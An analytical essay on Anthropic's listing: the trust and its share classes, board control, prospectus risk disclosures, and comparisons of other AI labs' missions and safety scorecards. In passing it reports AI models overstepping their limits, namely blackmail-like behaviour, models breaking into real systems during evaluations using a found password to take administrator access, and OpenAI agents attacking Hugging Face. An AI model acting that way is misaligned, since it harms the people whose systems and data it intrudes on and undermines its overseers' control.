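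The trust has five seats, four of which were occupied at the time of the filing. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July (Anthropic, 2026). The fourth trustee is Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, whose appointment Kahn (2026) reported five days before the filing. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

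Anthropic says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, which seems fair. Bernanke probably knows more than most AI researchers about making an unpopular decision in a crisis, but he would have to rely on others to tell him whether a model was dangerous, as OpenAI's directors had to in 2023.

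### Who votes on what

Lichtenberg (2026) describes Anthropic's five classes of stock and their voting rights in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9 per cent in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1 per cent on most matters, but none on the trust's directors | No |
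| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes the trust's directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic told buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". But if most of the founders cannot agree on how to cast their 50.1 per cent of the votes, those votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the Class A shareholders effectively decide.

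Ben Mann is not among the seven founders who will control Anthropic, though the company says it is "still fair" to call him a cofounder (Dina, 2026).

Founders usually keep control through shares that carry extra votes, as Zuckerberg does at Meta, and lose votes as they sell or donate those shares. That would have been awkward for Anthropic's founders, who have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic shares. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's stake at only about 2 per cent. The Class F share carries the same votes however little stock the founders own, and Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98 per cent without losing those votes.

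The mission partly explains this unusual design, which lets the founders donate their wealth without handing the company to other shareholders. But the mission isn't needed to explain why founders want control, since nearly half the technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, and most of them had not warned about human extinction.

The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will then divide into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms. In any one year, a hostile buyer could replace only about a third of the directors who answer to ordinary shareholders, and would still face the trust's directors. The trustees would be at their strongest then, but that may be decades away.

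### The seventh director

The trust fills three of the seven seats on Anthropic's board without anyone else's approval, and the founders' votes effectively fill another three. NPR reports that the trust appoints four of the seven directors, but Ortutay reports for AP that the trust only nominates the seventh, who cannot join or leave the board without the consent of its nominating committee.

The two accounts are consistent. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) read the charter and found that the trust has the right to elect a majority of the board, "with additional approval requirements for one seat". Anthropic likewise writes on the prospectus's cover that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors. So the trust chooses and elects the seventh director, and the nominating committee can veto both the appointment and any later removal.

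The founders' side is likely to control that committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on it, but exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board. It used the exemption to appoint Daniela Amodei, a founder who is its president and Dario's sister, to the committee, where she can help veto one of the trust's choices.

NPR's count of four is correct, but it makes the trust sound stronger than it is. In a dispute, the trust and the founders can each count on three of the seven votes. The deciding vote belongs to someone both sides accepted and neither can remove alone.

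### How three disputes would go

If the trustees want Anthropic to hold back a new model for more testing and management refuses, their options depend on the company's Risk Report. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is good enough. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) states that the trust can stop company decisions. It can do so directly if the Risk Report relies heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous, because the trustees must approve such a report. Otherwise they have to go through the board.

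The board can order a delay if four directors vote for it, so the trust's three directors would need the seventh to join them. If the seventh sided with management, the trustees would lose four to three, even if they had replaced their own three directors with more stubborn people. The three might not follow the trustees anyway, because directors owe their duties to the company and must balance the mission against profit. Stavros Gadinis, the law professor, told Ortutay that the trust "cannot determine the everyday decisions of these directors". Management therefore wins unless the seventh director sides with the trustees or the Risk Report needs their approval. A company can also release a model while its trustees are still looking for new directors.

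Replacing the chief executive takes the same four votes, because the board, not the trust, appoints and dismisses him. If Amodei abstained because the vote concerned his own job, three votes out of six would not be a majority, so the seventh director would still decide. But in early October, one of the trust's four seats had been vacant since May. With that seat empty, the trust's three directors would outvote the founders' remaining two if Amodei abstained. If he voted, the sides would tie, and the certificate then in force let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

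If the trustees got four votes, Amodei would lose his job. He would probably stay on the board, because the founders elect the director who fills his seat. The founders could not use their 50.1 per cent to remove the directors who had voted against him, since only the trust elects those directors, but they could try to get rid of the trust.

According to NPR, abolishing the trust requires the agreement of all seven founders and the approval of a majority of shareholders with voting rights. If the founders' 50.1 per cent counts towards that majority, they need no other votes. However, Mowshowitz and Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor interviewed by NPR, both describe the founders as overruling the trust together with the employees, which suggests that they also need the employees' votes. A popular chief executive would probably get those votes, since OpenAI's employees sided overwhelmingly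 with Altman in 2023. The trustees have no vote on abolition, but a single founder who sides with them can block it.

Without the trust, Anthropic would still be a public benefit corporation, and its directors would still have to consider the mission. But none of them would be chosen by people outside the company who have no financial stake in it.

The new rule prevents outside investors from removing the trust without the founders, but it makes the trust more dependent on the founders. This makes sense if the main danger to the mission is impatient shareholders. It is much less useful if the danger is that the founders persuade themselves that a risky release serves the mission, as people who have given up other careers to build AI safely are capable of doing.

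Ordinary shareholders can do little to enforce the trust. Sharma reports that an investor or group must hold at least 10 per cent of the relevant voting shares for a year before suing over a breach of the agreement, and must keep that stake until the case ends. In a company worth more than $1 trillion, such a stake would likely be worth tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, Anthropic and the founders' company can each enforce the agreement separately. Suing over Anthropic's duties as a public benefit corporation is a different kind of claim, for which listing lowered the minimum stake to $2 million of stock.

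### What Anthropic told investors

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted more than 90 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus, about a third of the document. The risk factors ran to nearly 70,000 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It disclosed that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail, and that four of its models had broken into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

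Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks that Anthropic played the danger down in its prospectus. He found that the document mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most alignment problems as routine. He thinks the company wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. He also reports that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company told investors it would lose to its competitors if it failed at this. Six weeks earlier, Amodei had cited AI improving AI as a reason for the whole industry to slow down. The two statements are compatible, since a company can want an industry-wide slowdown and still plan to win if there isn't one. But an investor who read only the prospectus would have learned more about the competition than about the reasons to slow down.

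On profit, Anthropic told investors only that it must balance profit against its mission, as every public benefit corporation must. This is a weaker commitment than its reputation might suggest, because it does not require the company to put the mission first. Anthropic also told investors that safety assessments may lead it to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use.

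Passages like these do little to bind the company, because they warn of what may happen without promising to prevent it. The phrase "may lead us to delay" leaves Anthropic free never to delay anything. But American investors can sue over important statements in a prospectus that were false or misleading when the company issued it. For example, Anthropic wrote that its Frontier Red Team analyses whether each model could help cyberattackers before the company releases it. If the team had not been doing that, shareholders who lost money might have a case. The provisions that bind Anthropic's future conduct are in the charter and the trust agreement, which it filed alongside the prospectus.

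Anthropic's warnings to investors protect its freedom to follow its mission but give it no more reason to do so. An investor who bought shares after reading that safety might delay a release would struggle to claim that a delay came as a surprise. OpenAI got similar protection in 2019 by telling investors to think of their money as a donation. Anthropic's warnings would also help it if it neglected safety and its share price collapsed after a disaster, because it had told investors about that risk too.

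The warnings to investors don't protect Anthropic from the people a disaster would hurt, most of whom would never have bought its shares. Those people could use the warnings against it. California's suit against OpenAI depends on whether an attack was foreseeable, and a company that has described a danger to investors in detail will find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

### The money and the pledge

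NPR reports that each of the seven founders held a stake worth more than $20 billion after the listing. The company's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion in shares, an average of about $44 million each, though the shares are surely spread unevenly. Employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day.

If the founders keep their pledge, they will together give away more than $110 billion, and a founder with $20 billion will keep $4 billion. The pledge is a real sacrifice by most people's standards and makes it less plausible that they are motivated by money. It does less to remove the conflict between safety and the share price, since $4 billion is still a fortune and a higher price means more money for the causes they support. Anthropic also put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5 per cent of the company, into its own Public Benefit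 Fund. Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported before the listing. The OpenAI Foundation has a much larger share of OpenAI, 26 per cent, and also has power over the board.

Tallarita worries more about other people's financial stakes in the company. He told NPR that if Anthropic makes a safety decision that hurts its profits, "the stock price will react", and investors will have reason to pressure the company. Outside investors cannot outvote the founders, so the pressure would have to work through people who matter to Anthropic, above all employees whose savings are in its stock. Sarah Kreps of Cornell expects the new wealth to "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes" inside the company. She also told Ortutay that competition from less restricted Chinese models might tempt Anthropic and OpenAI to loosen the restrictions on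 their own models. She added that people in Silicon Valley who are sure they are doing good may not ask the right questions about how to measure it.

Amodei replied to such doubts on the day of the listing. He said that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and would stay under human control. He added that the company would not give in to commercial or political pressure, and that the money strengthened its resolve. This went further than the prospectus, in which, by Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic treated pacing as something the whole industry had to do together. A speech on the trading floor is less binding than a statement in a legal filing, but eleven days later Amodei supported his pledge by announcing the six-week training delay.

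Anthropic could probably delay a launch for three months without financial trouble, but a two-year delay would be much harder to afford. Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, a board should ask its finance chief to model a 90-day delay, because a company won't use a safeguard that would cause a financial crisis. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing, took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, and generated more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. Its existing models would keep earning during a delay. The strain would come from its computing contracts, which Mills puts at $750 billion. Some require minimum payments regardless of customer demand, and missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others.

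These contracts also help explain why Anthropic went public despite having so much cash. It was still raising money to stay at the frontier, the reason it had given since its founding, though a competitor with the same bills and no mission would also have gone public.

Gadinis sees one advantage in being public, because investors will ask many questions and he expects Anthropic to answer them, partly because the law requires it and partly because it wants their trust. The publication of the trust agreement supports his view. But investors will mostly ask about things that affect the share price, and a small chance of a global catastrophe may not affect it, since investors who predicted the catastrophe could not use their profits.

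### OpenAI stays private

Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft for a public listing on 1 June, and OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for its own later that month. On 11 September Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not list in 2026. "Given everything happening with safety," he said, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reports that he was happy to do the necessary safety work "as a private company".

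OpenAI had been moving towards a delay well before Altman gave that reason. *The New York Times* reported in June that the company was leaning towards listing in 2027 (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). One of its main considerations was SpaceX, whose shares had jumped after its listing and then quickly tumbled. OpenAI hoped for a valuation of around $1 trillion, so it had good reason to avoid a similar fall. Markets were volatile in June and still were in September, as the war with Iran pushed up oil prices and inflation forecasts. By 22 August, Wiredesk's *Anthropic files confidential S-1 for IPO, plans super-voting shares to shield founders* (2026) described the move to 2027 as already made.

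OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, which made safety more urgent and may explain why Altman so firmly ruled out going public in 2026. He also argued that OpenAI should stay private because it needed to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". He said this was why it had put up with such a complicated structure for so long. But OpenAI already had shareholders, and the Foundation's safety committee could keep its power to stop a release after a listing. The main change would have been a public share price, which would have fallen every time the committee used that power.

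OpenAI's finances do not settle the question. Garfinkle (2026) notes in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that investors had put more than $180 billion into the company and were still waiting for a way to cash out. That was a reason to list soon, but Altman's remark that OpenAI felt no pressure suggests it could still raise money privately. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter, so OpenAI's business was not obviously struggling. Garfinkle accepts that the safety fears are valid, but wonders whether executives find it easier to talk about a future apocalypse than about present concerns.

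Anthropic's record share sale in November shows that investors were willing to buy into a leading AI company that autumn, so OpenAI may have lost something by waiting. Nobody at OpenAI could have known that in June, when a delay looked like ordinary caution after SpaceX's fall. Altman probably meant what he said about safety, but he said it eleven weeks after the delay was first reported. Commercial reasons were enough to explain the delay, so his mission seems to have been more a justification for it than a cause.

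## Comparing what AI companies say with what they do

Altman wanted OpenAI to stay private so that it could make decisions its shareholders might dislike. Ilya Sutskever had gone much further in June 2024, when he co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). The company promised to build only a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) and to sell nothing until it had built one.

### Four companies with other aims

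SSI's founders said this plan would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (机器之心, 2026) reports that for two years the company published no research, and its website offered little more than a short mission statement and a way to apply for jobs. Sutskever became chief executive in July 2025. The founders' announcement mentioned no nonprofit, trust or other outside body with power over the company, so keeping the promise depends on Sutskever and his investors.

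The promise has constrained SSI less than it might seem. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) describes SSI as having no product, no revenue and a $32 billion valuation. By August 2026 it had raised $7 billion, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026), so it does not need customers yet. Investors also put $2 billion into Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab in 2025, before it had released anything, so they may have been paying for famous researchers as much as for a mission.

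Sutskever's refusal to sell Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is better evidence of his commitment to its mission. CNBC reported that Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025. Sutskever said he wanted to see the work through, and Meta hired his co-founder Daniel Gross instead. DeepMind's founders had accepted a similar offer from Google in 2014, largely to get access to its computing power. Still, Sutskever would also have had reason to refuse if he simply expected SSI to be worth much more later.

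SSI has since begun to look more like its competitors. In July 2026 it took a "substantial" investment from Nvidia, which SSI said would give it ten times as much computing power within a year. Nvidia sells the chips, so it gains when SSI grows quickly. Sutskever had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that he now saw more value in releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it could do. By late August 2026 investors were hinting that a first model was close, though it is unclear whether SSI has released one. There is a respectable safety argument for gradual release, which OpenAI has made for years, but it would also let SSI start earning money.

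Meta's mission fits its existing business much better. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone, an AI that knows its users deeply and helps them reach their own goals. He contrasted this with companies that want to automate all valuable work. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so he can pursue this aim or drop it. That December, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads it shows them, and in most countries they could not opt out. The mission did not constrain Meta here, because an assistant that knows its users deeply is also very useful to advertisers, and any advertising company that had one would have been tempted to do the same.

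Zuckerberg also became more cautious about releasing models openly. In 2024 he had argued that open models were better for the world as well as for Meta. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, so the company would have to be careful about what it released. That concern may be sincere, but Meta also had a new commercial reason to keep its models to itself, because it had just spent $14.3 billion on a stake in the data company Scale AI, in a deal that brought in Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to run Meta's AI work.

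Liang Wenfeng, who controls DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI and that its problem was access to advanced chips, not money. His hedge fund financed DeepSeek, so he had no outside investors to satisfy. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its best model, the reasoning model R1, under a licence that let anyone use, change and sell it. This gave competitors valuable technology for free, and Liang's preference for research over profit probably helps explain the decision. But Alibaba, an ordinary Chinese technology company, was also releasing strong open models, and Liang said that openness attracted talent.

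Chinese law constrains DeepSeek more visibly than the company's mission does. Rules from 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek's chatbot would not discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Liang has not promised to keep AGI out of the state's hands, and such a promise would mean little because he could hardly refuse his government's terms or sue over them, as Anthropic could in the United States.

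Google DeepMind says it aims to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet. In February 2025 Google removed a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis helped write the post explaining the new principles and arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. By May 2026 Google had signed an "any lawful use" contract with the Pentagon, which would have been awkward to reconcile with the old pledge.

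Google was also slow to publish safety information about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released in March 2025. About three weeks later, it published a short report. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking a commitment it had made at the Seoul summit. Google said it was keeping its commitments. It had labelled the first release experimental, although the public could use it.

### Whether to hand decisions to AI

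In November 2026 several of these companies' leaders argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions to AI. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should give superintelligent systems some of its decision-making power. She cited Amodei, who had said in February that society would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" and had imagined in a 2024 essay an economy in which AI systems distribute resources. He had also said that people would often want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

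Wang wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Amodei replied on the day of Mills's report that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He too called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*), but he had mixed views on letting AI finish particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

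That leaves less disagreement than the headlines suggested, but it is hard to separate governing from finishing a task. Suppose a government lets an AI decide every application for disability benefit because it makes fewer mistakes than officials do. Each decision is a task, but after ten years nobody in the department may understand the system well enough to overrule it. The government would then have handed over part of its power without voting to do so.

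Commentators disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he did not address his earlier remarks. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks one can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover. Williams also thinks other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found that the denial matched everything else Amodei had said publicly. The closest he could find to a contrary statement was an old Anthropic slide, which Mills quotes as describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz doubts that the slide went through full corporate approval. Although someone at Anthropic wrote the slide, it is poor evidence of what the chief executive believes.

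Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeated slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who now runs Microsoft's AI work, agreed with him about the slogans. Rivals had a reason to use these slogans, because some AI leaders feared that talk of handing decisions over to AI was feeding a public backlash. Amodei had commercial reasons to answer quickly, since Anthropic had listed its shares six days earlier and they had just fallen below their offer price.

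His complaint also applies to Anthropic. The company said Claude was already writing over 90 per cent of its code in September. When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, he noted that OpenAI has predicted it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Both companies are therefore giving AI more of the work of building its successors, which is where losing control would matter most. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also matched Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access.

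A clearer difference appeared on 30 November, when Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay. The delay was mainly meant to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Hours later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that keeping people in control was a reason both to go on building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wanted laboratories to agree on those limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Landymore joked that somebody ought to do something about Altman's worry, which is a little unfair because one company's limit would not bind the others. But Anthropic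 had accepted a delay before any other company agreed to one, and OpenAI's proposal did not require OpenAI to do the same.

Some people who build AI systems do not expect anyone to keep control of them. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, writes about this in a personal capacity in *The Silent Consensus* (2026). He told a Harvard audience that people in the industry share an "intuition that it is inevitable" that machines will take over the running of society, not a belief that this would be good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large laboratory who said that rule by AI was "not my preferred outcome" but that he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. A mission to keep people in charge can't constrain a company much if its staff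 think rule by AI is inevitable. None of the companies in this dispute has adopted the plan of not building superintelligence, which Mowshowitz believes is the only one that avoids a handover without being at least as bad in other ways.

Amodei also wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He was writing about elected governments, so Anthropic's own conduct doesn't contradict him, but Abiri gives a reason to ask how far the company applies this principle to itself. In 2023 Anthropic invited a representative group of about a thousand Americans to propose principles for an AI model. Only about half of their list overlapped with Anthropic's own, and a model trained on it showed less bias and performed as well on language and reasoning tests. Anthropic did not mention this experiment in public consultation in the much longer constitution it published for Claude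 in 2026, which places the company's instructions above those of customers and users.

### Scoring commitments and conduct

Outsiders have tried to compare companies more systematically by scoring them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the policies that twelve companies had published on catastrophic risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the earliest of these. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and explained each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, scored lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

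A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median of the twelve companies assessed. To illustrate the calculation, if one company scores 60 and 20 on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 10 and 50, their averages are 40 and 30, but a company that copied the better practice on each would average 55. Companies could therefore promise far more by adopting practices already in use, though it might be hard for one company to adopt them all at once.

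The twelve companies scored lowest in areas that companies afraid of AI should care about most. Most scored near zero on looking for unidentified risks. None reached 25 per cent on saying how much risk it would accept, and they usually used words such as "severe" instead of numbers. Anthropic scored much higher than the others on having an executive responsible for risk, with 75 per cent against a median of zero.

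These scores measure what companies wrote, so a company that published an excellent framework and ignored it would score well. The study also predates the 2026 rewrite in which Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework. This gives companies some reason to write vaguer frameworks, although the fine is tiny for a company worth a trillion dollars.

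The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, assesses AI companies' conduct as well as their policies. In July 2025 its reviewers graded seven companies on 33 indicators. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. xAI and Meta each got a D, with xAI slightly ahead, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI and DeepSeek each got an F. The four companies whose founders had warned about AI ranked in the top four.

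If the order were random, those four would come out on top only one time in 35. This is weaker evidence that missions matter than the odds suggest, because two of the other three companies are Chinese, with different laws and disclosure habits. Without them, Meta is the only company left for comparison, and it would come last of five by chance one time in five. The institute is also not a neutral judge, since it cares most about the risks that Anthropic's founders talk about, and one of its own founders, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic.

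The ranking changes when researchers measure something else. In December 2025, a team from Stanford and other universities scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclosed about their models. IBM, whose founding had nothing to do with catastrophic AI risk, scored 95. xAI scored 14, and the average was about 41. IBM sells to large businesses that want documentation, which probably explains its score better than any mission would. Another group used public evidence to check whether 16 companies had kept the voluntary commitments they made to the White House starting in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent.

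Anthropic scores well on catastrophic risk, but a strong mission does not reliably produce a good score, and xAI is the clearest counterexample. Even where strong missions and good scores go together, the scores could have other causes. Anthropic and OpenAI are at the frontier, so regulators and journalists watch them closely, and they can afford large policy teams. Anthropic also invented the kind of document that Stelling and colleagues scored. People who worry about existential risk may choose to work at companies that share their worry, and then write better policies whatever the founders believe.

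There are also too few companies to separate these causes. That would require several companies of similar size, in the same country and selling similar products, that differed only in their missions, and no such group exists. SSI, whose promise is among the strictest, had published no framework, so neither Stelling and colleagues nor the institute scored it. Comparing one company with itself over time avoids some of these problems. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. Their missions had mostly stayed the same, so competition or cost is a more likely cause.

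### Hype, belief and legal control

Scholars disagree about what the missions are for. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that they help to attract money and keep governments from intervening. Ordinary hype fades when the product disappoints, but "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined date, so nobody can check the promise now and investors keep paying. Talk of existential risk also makes a speculative investment look like an ethical duty and private companies look like the proper guardians of humanity's future. Fletcher and Khan similarly argue that companies choose definitions of AGI that legitimise their existing businesses.

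SSI fits this account well, since investors backed it when it had nothing to sell. But parts of the argument now look weak. Belsunces Gonçalves described AGI as technically infeasible, and a year later AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Amodei's proposal to let outside testers block his company's models also counts against the claim about regulation. A company that wanted only to keep governments away would not propose that, although it might propose weaker rules to try to avoid stronger ones.

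In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao allows for more sincerity, arguing that OpenAI's mission may have begun as real idealism but became a formula for gathering talent, money and power. She says it works partly because it is so vague that the company's leaders can reinterpret it whenever they need to. OpenAI's record supports much of this. The best objection is that a vague mission can also restrict a company if someone else gets to interpret it. The same wording appears in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, where it helped two attorneys general keep the nonprofit in control.

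Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they argue have roots in eugenics. On their account, the search for a utopia or an escape from extinction draws attention and money away from people whom AI already harms. Their argument does not depend on the founders being cynical, since true believers could do the same damage. They also argue on engineering grounds that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and they prefer AI built for defined purposes. The near-zero scores for finding unknown risks lend the testing argument some support. Their history is less useful for explaining a particular decision, because you cannot predict what someone will do from the origins of their ideas. Altman and Amodei drew on many of the same ideas and made different choices about the Pentagon.

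A much older theory supports the view that sincere beliefs affect decisions. In 1984 the management scholars Donald Hambrick and Phyllis Mason argued that companies come to reflect their top executives, who cannot take in every fact about a complicated situation and so fill the gaps with their own experience and values. Hambrick later added that this matters most where executives have a lot of discretion. AI founders have an unusual amount of it, because they face great uncertainty and several of them cannot easily be outvoted. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the sort of decision the theory would predict.

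A belief in AI's dangers can support almost any decision. It led Anthropic both to turn away Chinese-owned customers and to seek money from Gulf monarchies. There is also a selection problem, because founders whose beliefs ruled out building frontier models would not be running frontier companies. The only founders anyone can study are those whose beliefs allowed them to compete. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon, quoted by Mowshowitz, described the result as organisations that "converge to bringing it about faster", whatever their original goal, where "it" is the arrival of AGI.

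Corporate-law scholars tend to care more about who can overrule founders than about what founders believe. Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita studied a 2019 statement in which more than 180 American chief executives committed to serving workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita asked the companies who had approved signing it, and only one of the 48 that answered said its board had. They concluded that the chief executives did not expect the statement to change how they ran their companies, since a board would normally approve a major change. They argue that leaders will not sacrifice shareholders' interests for other people unless something gives them a reason to, such as a law or different incentives.

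Abiri reaches a similar conclusion about AI. He calls the problem one of "institutional design", because a company keeps voluntary principles only until they become inconvenient, and he does not accuse Anthropic of bad faith. He wants public institutions to decide the principles that govern AI.

This explains the broken promises better than the kept ones. Nobody could have forced Anthropic to refuse the Pentagon, and it kept refusing even after that became extremely inconvenient. Control rights can also fail. OpenAI's board had undisputed power to dismiss Altman, but had to take him back within days of using it. Abiri's solution has a further difficulty, because the Pentagon, which wanted the limits removed, is itself a public institution, though Abiri wants the legislature to decide.
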